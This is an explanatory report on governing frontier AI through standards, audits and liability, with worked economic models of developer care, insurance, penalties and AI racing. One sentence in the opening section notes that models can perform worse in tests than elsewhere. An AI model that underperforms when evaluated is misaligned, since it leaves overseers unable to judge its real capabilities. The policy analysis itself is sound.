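# Standards, audits and liability as instruments for governing frontier AI development

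## What standards, audits and liability are meant to correct

Standards, audits and liability are three ways of getting companies to take more care than they would on their own. A standard is a rule that a company must meet, normally before it can do any harm. An audit examines what the company does while it operates. Liability is a duty to pay for harm that has happened. Food producers and banks have worked under all three for decades. Researchers and lawmakers are now adapting them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them.

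Definitions of frontier AI differ. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it by danger, as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it by performance, as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. A definition based on performance is easier to apply, because a model doesn't have to be shown to be dangerous before it is selected for checking.

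The case for standards, audits and liability depends on the claim that the companies that train frontier AI models would spend too little on safety if left alone. This is not obvious, because a company with a reputation for dangerous products loses customers, and its managers would be exposed to the same dangers as everyone else. The usual argument for the claim is based on what buyers can see, who gets hurt, and what rivals do.

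### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

Customers can usually respond to a careless seller by going elsewhere. That works well enough when a restaurant has dirty tables, but much less well when there are bacteria in minced beef or bad loans on a bank's books. Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party to a transaction knows something important that the other cannot easily find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a large information asymmetry in AI. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Outsiders cannot check the work by repeating it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

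Brundage and colleagues point out that caution costs a developer money, while a less cautious developer can make the same safety claims at lower expense. Buyers who would pay extra for the safer model cannot tell which one it is, so the cautious developer never receives that extra money.

A developer may not know how dangerous its own model is, a problem that food and finance share only in part. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current tests do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release, and models can perform worse in tests than they do elsewhere. Requiring a developer to disclose what it knows would narrow the gap in knowledge between the company and the public, but would not by itself reveal dangers the company has missed.

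Even fully informed buyers would have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Helbling's introduction for the International Monetary Fund, *What Are Externalities?* (2010), observes that decisions to produce and consume often affect people who are not directly involved in the transaction. Here, an externality means a cost that an activity imposes on people who are neither its buyer nor its seller. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images without the consent of the person they depict, the user gets the images and the developer may get a fee, but the victim bears a cost that the price does not include.

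*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) usefully distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's own customers from those that hurt outsiders. Market pressure helps somewhat to prevent accidents that hurt customers but does far less when the victims are outsiders, and Trout thinks it is weakest for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and recommends a form of compulsory insurance, which is a reason for caution about the recommendation, though the distinction does not depend on it.

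Competition is the third part of the argument. A developer that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to one that does not. If developers each cut safety spending to keep up with rivals, the result can be a race to the bottom, which leaves all of them worse off than if none had cut it. In an example with invented numbers, two developers can each test a new model thoroughly or skip the tests. If both test, each earns 10. If only one skips, it earns 12 from its head start and the other earns 5. If both skip, neither has a head start, both have a riskier product, and each earns 7. Skipping earns more whatever the rival does (12 against 10, or 7 against 5), so both skip and earn 7 when they could have earned 10. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the safety problem among AI companies as a collective action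 problem of this sort.

In the same example, an outside rule that imposed a penalty of 3 for skipping tests would lower the payoff from skipping from 12 to 9 in one case and from 7 to 4 in the other, making testing the better choice in both. But if inspectors catch only half of those who skip, the expected penalty falls to 1.5 and skipping is again the better choice. At that rate of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 4 to deter skipping. This is one reason why a standard without a credible check may change very little.

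More competition does not always mean less safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single AI provider that licenses its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it can negotiate do not fully compensate it for the benefits its safety work brings to others.

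The agencies in this model have a reason to be careful because they bear the losses from their own accidents. Without that incentive, the reassuring result has much less support. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main model has only one provider, so it contains no race between frontier developers. It does establish that the effect of competition depends on who bears the loss.

Some of the evidence on whether real developers are racing in this sense is informed opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant revised their scores after reading other participants' comments and concluding that cutting corners on safety and pressure to deploy could lead to severe harm. A contrasting comment was that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear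 plant, because they fear a public and regulatory backlash. Both views may be right, since a disaster would damage every developer's reputation, but the developer that cut the corner would bear only part of that damage.

### Before, during and after harm

The instruments take effect at different times, and this determines who has to know what. The writer of a standard has to know in advance which precautions are worth their cost, which is hard when the technology is new and the regulated company understands it better than the regulator does.

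An auditor can start with less knowledge of what developers should do, but needs access to what they are doing. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. In a third-party audit, the auditor comes from outside the firm and assesses it against a standard or the firm's own claims. People who rely on the result must then judge the auditor, which is another information problem. If the firm chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest that favours lenient findings. An audit also cannot compel a firm to act by itself, so someone, such as a regulator, customer or insurer, has to care about a bad result.

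Liability requires less foresight from the state than standards or audits do, because no official has to tell the company how to be safe. A court acts only after an accident, but the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to use its own knowledge to prevent one. After an accident, the victim has to identify the responsible party, bring a case and collect the money. A company that cannot pay the damages a court could order is judgment-proof, and the threat of liability deters it too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that harm from AI is also hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders and users all contribute to the outcome.

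| | Standards | Audits | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before harm | During operation | After harm |
| Who needs to know what | The rule-writer: which precautions are worth requiring | The auditor: what the firm really does | The court: who caused the harm and how large it was; sometimes also how careful the firm was |
| Food | HACCP rules: producers find and monitor the steps where food can become unsafe | Supplier audits: inspectors check a producer's plant and records | Product liability: people whom unsafe food has made ill sue for damages |
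| Finance | Bank capital rules: banks keep a minimum cushion against losses | Financial statement audits: accountants check a company's published accounts | Shareholder and auditor liability: investors sue over losses from false accounts |
| Frontier AI | Safety frameworks: developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them | Developer audits: outside experts check safety claims and practices | AI lawsuits: people who suffer harm sue the developer |

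HACCP stands for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The bottom row of the table is much less settled than the two above. Developers write their own safety frameworks, even where the law now requires one, whereas banks do not write their own capital rules. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, which they define as involving deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist.

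*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full, whether they would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, these considerations favour different instruments. Developers know more than regulators, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cause more harm than a developer could pay for, and victims may be unable to trace their losses to the developer, which favours rules set in advance. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984), concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and those who cause harm do not face the full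 threat of liability.

### Process standards and performance standards

A process standard prescribes the steps a firm must take, such as heating milk to a given temperature for a given time. A performance standard sets a measurable result, such as a limit on the number of bacteria in the milk, and leaves the method to the firm. American policy has favoured performance standards since the early 1990s, when, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, a president ordered federal agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible. Performance standards are attractive because they let a firm look for the cheapest way to reach the target.

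A performance standard is feasible only if somebody can measure the result, preferably before anyone gets hurt. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) discuss what regulators can do when firms differ greatly and their results are hard to monitor. The regulator can require each firm to plan by identifying its own hazards, choosing controls and keeping records that an inspector can read. Their leading food example is HACCP. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to draw up HACCP plans. This is still a process standard, but it mostly prescribes management steps and leaves the technical details to the firm.

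Such a rule lets the people who know most about the plant make the decisions. It also gives a great deal of discretion to the firm whose incentives caused the concern, and that firm may write an excellent plan and still have a dirty floor. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that what counts as good management is ambiguous.

Bank capital rules are closer to performance standards. A supervisor can calculate the ratio of a bank's capital to its assets, and the bank can reach the required figure by raising money from its owners or by lending less. But the ratio is only a proxy for what the public wants, which is for the bank not to fail. Frontier AI lacks even a good proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts it with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Nobody can yet give robust assurances of that kind for an AI model.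 Unsurprisingly, safety frameworks resemble HACCP plans more than capital ratios, and they have the same weakness as those plans.

### Negligence and strict liability

Liability also concerns results, and *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation* classes it with rules about ends rather than means. This is fully true only of strict liability, one of its two main forms, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. Under negligence, the other main form, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so its methods matter too.

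Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) compares what a court must establish under strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, once it is clear who caused the harm, the court needs to observe only the harm itself. Under negligence, it must also determine how much care the firm should have taken and how much it actually took. A court cannot easily include precautions that leave no trace in its definition of due care. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Negligence gives the driver no reason to take a precaution that the court will never see, while strict liability does, because fewer accidents mean fewer payments. Negligence is the dominant rule, and Shavell notes that the law keeps strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

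A developer might run every test customary in the industry and release a model that a criminal then uses to disable a hospital's computers. Under strict liability, the developer must pay if the court accepts that it caused the harm, which is contestable when a criminal carried out the attack. Under negligence, the court must also decide whether a reasonable developer would have tested further, and the field has little settled practice to guide that decision. Here the three instruments begin to depend on one another, because a standard can give the court a measure of reasonable care and an audit can supply a record of whether the developer took it.

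### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about how well standards, audits and liability work comes from several kinds of research. Mathematical models make the incentives explicit, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions. Statistical studies can compare illness or bank losses before and after a rule took effect, though other things usually changed in the same years. Case reports reconstruct how audits missed disasters, but seldom cover disasters that audits prevented. Field experiments, which randomly assign firms to different arrangements, give the strongest evidence about cause, but only for the firms and settings they covered. Court records show what victims claimed and sometimes what they won, but omit most of the harm that never led to a suit. Observing AI rules in force gives the most direct evidence on frontier developers, but the rules are new, and incidents are so little reported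 that it is hard to tell whether companies that comply are any safer.

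## Economic theory of when a firm takes enough care

The standard economic model of accidents starts with one firm deciding how much to spend on preventing them. Its spending on care is x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. If an accident happens, the firm loses L. A firm that looks only at its expected costs therefore chooses x to minimize x + p(x)L.

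The accident does total harm h, so the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. If L, the accident's cost to the firm, equals h, the firm faces the same costs as society and chooses this level of care. If L is less than h, it spends too little on care.

Suppose a developer can test its models thoroughly for $50 million a year, and testing lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. Expected harm falls from $200 million a year to $100 million, so society gains $100 million a year from tests that cost $50 million. These numbers are invented, and no real developer could reliably estimate either probability, but they are enough to show what each instrument changes.

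### Strict liability and negligence

Strict liability makes L equal to h, provided the firm always has to pay and is always able to. The developer then tests, because spending $50 million saves it $100 million in expected damages.

Suppose a court applying a negligence rule correctly decides that due care includes the tests. A developer that runs them spends $50 million and owes nothing after an accident, while one that skips them faces expected damages of $200 million. The same reasoning applies whenever the court sets due care at the socially best level. A firm that meets the standard won't take more care, because it is already free of liability. Taking less would cost it more, in care and expected damages combined, than complying. Shavell credits these results to Brown, who published them in 1973. They depend on the court getting the standard right. If courts set due care too low and firms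 know it, firms will take only the care required.

Firms do too much of a risky activity under negligence, even when the standard of care is perfect. A tested model still causes $100 million of expected harm a year, and the tests cost $50 million a year. Under strict liability the developer pays for both, so it will not release a model that earns less than $150 million a year. Under negligence a developer that tests pays only for the tests. It would release a model that earns $80 million a year, even if the model has no value beyond those earnings. Shavell (2024), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, cites the general advantages of strict liability in controlling risk and criticises courts for refusing to apply it to common dangerous activities, such as hunting and construction.

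Strict liability can weaken a firm's incentive to take care when several firms contribute to one accident. If the developer and two companies that build on its model each pay a third of the damages, the developer's tests save it only about $33 million, so it skips them. Under negligence, a developer that skipped its tests owes all of the damages if the other two took due care. Shavell concludes that negligence gives better incentives when such firms act independently.

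### Firms that cannot pay

Now suppose that the developer has only $20 billion to lose, counting everything its owners would forfeit in bankruptcy. A $100 billion judgment would cost it no more than a $20 billion one. Halving the chance of an accident saves it 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million a year, so it does not spend $50 million on tests. Society loses a net $50 million a year as a result. Under strict liability, testing pays for the developer only if it has at least $50 billion to lose.

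The judgment-proof problem arises when a firm could cause more harm than its assets would cover. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), an early treatment, gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may build a plant that it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety. In the paper's model, a firm with very few assets takes no care under strict liability, and above that level care rises with assets.

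The AI developer can also make the first mistake. Suppose an untested model would earn it $100 million a year. Its expected damages are 0.2% of $20 billion, or $40 million, so it releases the model and expects to keep $60 million. Yet the model would cost society $150 million a year even with the tests, and $200 million without them.

Shavell finds that limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability. A firm that takes due care escapes liability altogether under negligence, but under strict liability it only becomes less likely to have to pay. In this example, testing under negligence would save the $20 billion developer the full $40 million in expected liability, which is still not enough to justify testing. But the exposure needed to make testing worthwhile falls to $25 billion, half the level under strict liability, so a developer with $30 billion would test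 under negligence but not under strict liability. This complicates the case for strict liability, which controls the amount of risky activity better but can produce less care from firms whose assets are small compared with the harm they could cause.

Raising damages does not solve the problem. If a firm has only a one-in-two chance of having to pay, the usual remedy in theory is to double the damages, so that its expected payment again equals the expected harm. That works for a firm that can pay, but the $20 billion developer would lose the same $20 billion whether the court awarded $100 billion or $200 billion, and the chance of escaping liability would still cut its saving from testing to $10 million. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) applies the same reasoning to frontier developers, concluding that liability gives a company no financial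 reason to take proper care against harms that exceed its capitalisation. It also notes that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms anyway.

### What insurance, fines and required tests change

A developer in this position is unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. If it does not test, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover is $200 million a year, while its own expected loss without insurance is only $40 million. Most of the premium would go towards damages it could not have paid itself. Lawmakers who want such firms to carry insurance therefore have to require it.

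The table shows what the $20 billion developer chooses under several arrangements, all of which include strict liability. The choice depends on whether taking care saves the developer more than the $50 million it costs.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving from testing | Does it test? | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $20 million | No | The court: who caused the harm and how large it was |
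| Compulsory cover of $100 billion, with a lower premium for testing | $100 million | Yes | The insurer: whether the developer tested properly and how far that lowers the risk |
| Compulsory cover of $100 billion, with the same premium either way | None | No | The insurer: the average risk |
| A $40 million fine for skipping tests, imposed every time | $60 million | Yes | The regulator: whether tests are worth requiring, what skipping them saves, and whether the developer ran them |
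| No release without tests | Not applicable | Yes, if it releases a model | The regulator: whether tests are worth requiring and whether the developer ran them |

Insurance can therefore improve care or make it worse. If the insurer can verify that the developer tested, it can cut the premium from $200 million to $100 million, which gives the developer the same incentive to test as full liability would. If the insurer can't verify this, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the developer tests. The developer then loses even its original $20 million incentive to test, because it no longer bears any of the loss from an accident.

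An insurer can check a firm's care most easily when care means installing a device, and least easily when it depends on behaviour. Shavell's example of behaviour is how well a nuclear company trains its operators. In AI testing, an insurer could confirm fairly cheaply that a developer ran a particular test, but would find it harder to judge whether the test could have detected the danger.

The required cover can be less than the whole harm. Cover of $30 billion, added to the developer's own $20 billion, would put $50 billion at stake, the point at which testing breaks even. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, Shavell (2005) argues that the best requirement may well be less than full cover, because a firm may be unable to afford the premium in advance even when its activity would bring more benefit than expected harm.

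The same work compares compulsory insurance with a rule that firms must hold a minimum amount of assets. An asset rule keeps out the firms with the least to lose, which would take the least care, but it excludes some firms whose activity is worthwhile. A $50 billion requirement would shut out the $20 billion developer unless its owners put in more money. Compulsory insurance does better when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, but otherwise the asset rule may be preferable because it doesn't reduce any firm's incentive to take care.

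A similar problem arises in banking. Shavell notes that economists often assume governments insure bank deposits at a price that does not reflect each bank's risk. Such insurance encourages risky lending, and bank capital rules are one possible response.

A government could also charge the developer each year for the harm it is expected to cause, which is $200 million if it does not test and $100 million if it does. A company that could not pay for a $100 billion accident could pay this charge, and would then test. But the government would have to estimate the probability and size of the harm in advance, whereas a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm that occurred.

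### Liability compared with safety regulation

The first of Shavell's four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risk. In the companion model, Shavell assumes that each firm knows how much harm it could cause, while the regulator knows only how harm varies across firms. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for all firms, and its best choice is the level of care that suits the average firm. Under that standard, firms that pose more risk than average take too little care, and firms that pose less take too much.

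Suppose a second developer makes a smaller model whose worst accident would cost $10 billion, with the same probabilities and the same cost of testing. Testing this model would cost $50 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm. A rule that makes both developers test would gain society $50 million from the first and lose it $40 million on the second. Under liability, the second developer would correctly skip the tests, but the first would skip them too if each has $20 billion to lose. A uniform rule loses less when firms are more alike. This supports regulating frontier developers, which are few and build similar models, more than it supports applying the same rule to every company that uses AI.

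In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't, as a government agency with secret information about attackers could. If firms underestimate the harm, liability leaves them even further short of taking enough care, because they respond to the damages they expect to pay.

The second factor is the firm's ability to pay. Liability relies on the developer's fear of a $100 billion judgment it could never pay, while a required precaution makes it spend $50 million on tests, which it can afford.

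The third consideration is whether anyone would sue. Victims may not know what harmed them, or each may have lost too little to justify suing. If a million people lose $100 each and an individual suit costs $200, none has a financial reason to sue alone, although the total harm is $100 million. Proving causation is another obstacle. Shavell explains that courts traditionally hold a firm liable only if it more probably than not caused the harm. Under that rule, a firm that was 40% likely to be the cause pays nothing. Some courts have instead made firms pay in proportion to the probability, which would be 40% of the damages here. This can restore the incentive to take care, but only if the court can estimate the probability properly.

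Administrative cost, the last of the four, often favours liability, especially when accidents are rare. Courts act only after somebody suffers harm, while a regulator has to check firms every year, although random checks reduce the expense. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs, on average, a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

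Weighing all four factors, Shavell finds it broadly sensible that the law usually relies on liability for ordinary accidents and on substantial regulation for major hazards to health and the environment. The $100 billion accident resembles the major hazards because the developer could not pay for it. But regulation improves on liability in the example only because the regulator knows that the tests work.

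### Using liability and regulation together

A minimum standard can be combined with liability for any harm that still occurs. In Shavell's model, the prospect of damages leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore set the standard lower than it would without liability, which spares the less dangerous firms some unnecessary expense. Liability adds nothing to regulation if firms have so little to lose, or so little chance of being sued, that none would exceed the standard.

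Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue for using liability and regulation together even where every firm can pay and every victim sues, because firms don't know what a court will later count as due care. Suppose a developer with ample assets thinks a court would be 30% likely to find it negligent if it skipped the tests and 25% likely if it ran them. Its expected damages are $60 million without tests and $25 million with them. Testing would save it $35 million in damages, which is less than the tests cost. It therefore doesn't test, even though the tests are worth $100 million to society.

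Uncertainty about the legal standard can also lead a firm to take more care than is worthwhile. If the firm can predict fairly precisely how much care the court will require, a little extra care may remove most of the risk of losing. The working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), proves that firms take too much care when this uncertainty is small enough and too little when it is large enough. It gives genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with great uncertainty about the proper standard, and frontier AI seems to fit that description.

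A regulatory minimum helps when firms would otherwise take too little care, because it removes the chance that a court will accept less. The regulator should normally set the minimum below the level of care it wants, because the threat of liability pushes firms above the minimum. A minimum set at the ideal level would therefore lead them to take too much care. If firms already take too much care, any effective minimum makes matters worse.

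These conclusions assume that firms revise their expectations of the courts in a particular way once a standard exists, and that the regulator enforces the standard with certainty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the published article, found that the argument needed one more premise, which they considered mild. The 1987 version also suggests that regulation alone may be better for harms that are new and possibly catastrophic, if nobody could win a suit over them. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to combine regulation with liability, showing that negligence liability alone can fall short where damages cannot fully compensate victims, as with death or serious injury.

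In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts make mistakes, and that the risk of a mistaken judgment can discourage firms from entering a market or developing something useful. They conclude that where an activity benefits society more than it benefits the firm, compliance with a safety standard should sometimes reduce the firm's penalties and sometimes protect it from liability entirely. Van der Merwe and colleagues want lawmakers to be cautious about granting such protection to AI developers, since regulators may fall behind the technology or come under the industry's influence. Theory alone cannot settle whether the mistakes of courts or the gaps in standards are worse.

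### Doubts about product liability

The benefit of making firms liable to their own customers depends heavily on how much those customers know about product risks. In the model in Shavell's survey, customers who can see how dangerous each firm's product is will pay less for a dangerous one, so firms choose the right level of care without liability. If customers know only the average danger across the industry, no firm spends anything on care unless it is liable for the harm its product causes.

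Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that customers and regulators often know enough about a product's risks to press firms to make it safe. Widely sold products such as drugs and cars attract much attention, and studies of several such products found no measurable gain in safety from liability. Many victims also have insurance that already covers at least part of their losses. Polinsky and Shavell weigh these limited benefits against the high legal expenses of a system that handled an estimated 79,000 American product cases in 2006. They conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost where market pressure and regulation are strong.

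Goldberg and Zipursky reject this conclusion in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They say that the evidence falls far short of establishing it and that the comparison omits several benefits of liability. Polinsky and Shavell defended their position in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010). Goldberg and Zipursky are right that a few studies cannot settle the matter for products in general, particularly when regulation and market pressure already affected the products studied. But Polinsky and Shavell's cost figures still matter, because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims if they don't change anyone's behaviour.

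The scepticism applies much less when the victims are strangers to the firm. Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger for strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill or people living near a chemical factory that explodes. A chatbot user who acts on bad advice is a customer, but a patient in a hospital that criminals attack using an AI model is probably not.

### Detection and penalties

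A rule that requires testing deters a developer from skipping the tests only if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what the developer saves by breaking the rule. The $20 billion developer saves $50 million by skipping the tests but adds $20 million to its expected damages, so its net saving is $30 million. Liability alone is too weak to make this developer test, but it reduces the penalty that a regulator needs. That penalty must exceed $300 million if the regulator detects one violation in ten, or $60 million if it detects half of them.

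Audits can strengthen a rule by raising the chance of detection. If they raise it from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of a $100 million penalty rises from $10 million, which does not deter the developer, to $50 million, which does. But the expected cost depends on the chance that the developer pays the penalty, not only on the chance of detection. If auditors find half of all violations but the regulator penalises only half of those they report, the expected cost falls to $25 million and the developer skips the tests again.

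Wrongly failing careful developers also weakens the incentive to take care. If auditors catch half of the developers that skip their tests but wrongly fail 30% of those that run them, testing reduces the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points. With a $100 million penalty, that reduction is worth $20 million to the developer, which is less than it saves by skipping the tests. An audit that failed careful and careless firms equally often would give them no incentive to take care.

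Larger penalties can make up for weak detection only if the developer can pay them. With a 0.1% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $30 billion, and this developer has only $20 billion. Shavell mentions criminal liability as a remedy in such cases, since fear of prison may influence people who have too little money at stake. Competition raises the necessary penalty further, because a developer that breaks the rule gains a head start on its rivals in addition to saving $30 million.

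## Models of an AI race under rules and penalties

A developer with rivals has to consider what those rivals will do, as well as what an accident would cost. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, treat this as a game between two companies. Each company either cooperates, by maintaining an acceptable level of spending on responsible development, or defects, by cutting that spending to move faster.

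Five factors make companies more likely to cooperate. The first is trust that the other company will cooperate too. The other four concern payoffs: both companies gain a lot if both cooperate, a company loses little if it cooperates alone, it gains little if it defects while its rival cooperates, and both lose heavily if neither cooperates. Regulation and liability mostly work by lowering the payoffs from defecting.

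Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability, market forces and industry self-regulation have together raised the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers accept. They propose this explanation without testing it, and concede that an unidentified factor may be responsible. They do note that the American nuclear industry's self-regulation scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties.

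The argument assumes that moving first brings an advantage, which may not be true. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and face clearer regulation. AI development may also have no end point, so that companies compete repeatedly and can respond to each other's carelessness. Sudden progress would make cooperation harder. A company that leapt years ahead of its rivals could ignore market pressure, and courts might be unable to enforce a judgment against it. Askell and colleagues therefore expect oversight before release to work better than liability if progress is sudden.

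### A fixed fine and a growing prize

Suppose two developers each earn 6 if both are careful and 3 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it earns 8 and its careful rival earns 1. With these invented payoffs, going fast earns a developer 2 more whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to be careful doesn't remove the incentive to go fast.

An expected penalty above 2 makes care the better choice, so if the chance of detection is 25%, the fine must be above 8. A fine of 10 is enough because it lowers the average payoff from going fast by 2.5.

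Now suppose that the payoff from going fast alone rises to 20 and nothing else changes.

| A developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival is careful | Its payoff if the rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 1 |
| Fast, no fine | 8 | 3 |
| Fast, fine of 10 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast, larger prize, fine of 10 | 17.5 | 0.5 |

Going fast against a careful rival now gains a developer 14 before any fine, so at a 25% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 56 to keep both developers careful. The old fine still has some effect, because a developer whose rival is going fast does slightly better by being careful. In equilibrium, either one developer goes fast while the other is careful, or both choose at random, each going fast about 96% of the time.

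A fine of 56 is nearly three times what the winner earns, so a company with few other assets could not pay it. If the regulator can collect at most 20, it has to detect more than 70% of violations. If a statute fixes the maximum fine in dollars, the regulator therefore has to detect a larger share of violations as the prize grows, and eventually even perfect detection would not be enough.

The larger prize also changes when deterrence is worthwhile. One fast developer and one careful developer now earn a combined 21, compared with 12 if both are careful, so preventing the race benefits society only if going fast would cause more than 9 in harm to other people.

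### How many rivals there are and what they know

Each company in the two-developer game has only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

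A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. However, the chance of disaster also rises by ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

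When μ = 2 and e = 1, the teams in a two-team race choose complete safety. In a five-team race, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity (e) between the five teams cuts that chance to 20%.

Knowing more generally makes matters worse, as the model's formulas show for the same values of μ and e:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
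|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking more risks. If every team's capability is public, even a strong team takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

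The model contains no regulator, but it suggests that requiring developers to publish their progress could increase the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, and each can respond to what the other does. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds that threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

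If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, and if it is high, only mutual restraint is. The firms can restrain themselves without regulation, but secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

The difference comes mainly from whether competitors can respond to each other. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only encourage them to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up. Their result fits a long competition over successive AI models better than a race for one decisive breakthrough.

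Self-restraint has limits even in this model, because the firms consider only their own profits. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, profits grow 10% a year when both race, and the risk of disaster above the threshold is constant. Joint restraint is then worth more to the firms than racing only if that risk is at least 5% a year. At 3% they would race, however much a disaster would harm everyone else.

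### When penalties reduce welfare

A rule that slows every developer can do more harm than good. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines this using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy those who earn more. Developers in the model compete over many rounds for a final prize. Careful developers spend part of their earnings on safety each round and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones spend nothing on it and move faster. A disaster may wipe out everything an unsafe developer has earned.

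When the race is short and the prize is large, the results depend on the chance that skipping precautions leads to disaster. Suppose that skipping them makes developers 1.5 times as fast. If all developers skip precautions, they earn about 1.5 times as much per round but keep it only if they avoid a disaster, so as a group they do better this way when the chance of disaster is below 33%. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful, but the unsafe strategy spreads anyway, so regulation can help. Above 78%, careful development spreads without any rule.

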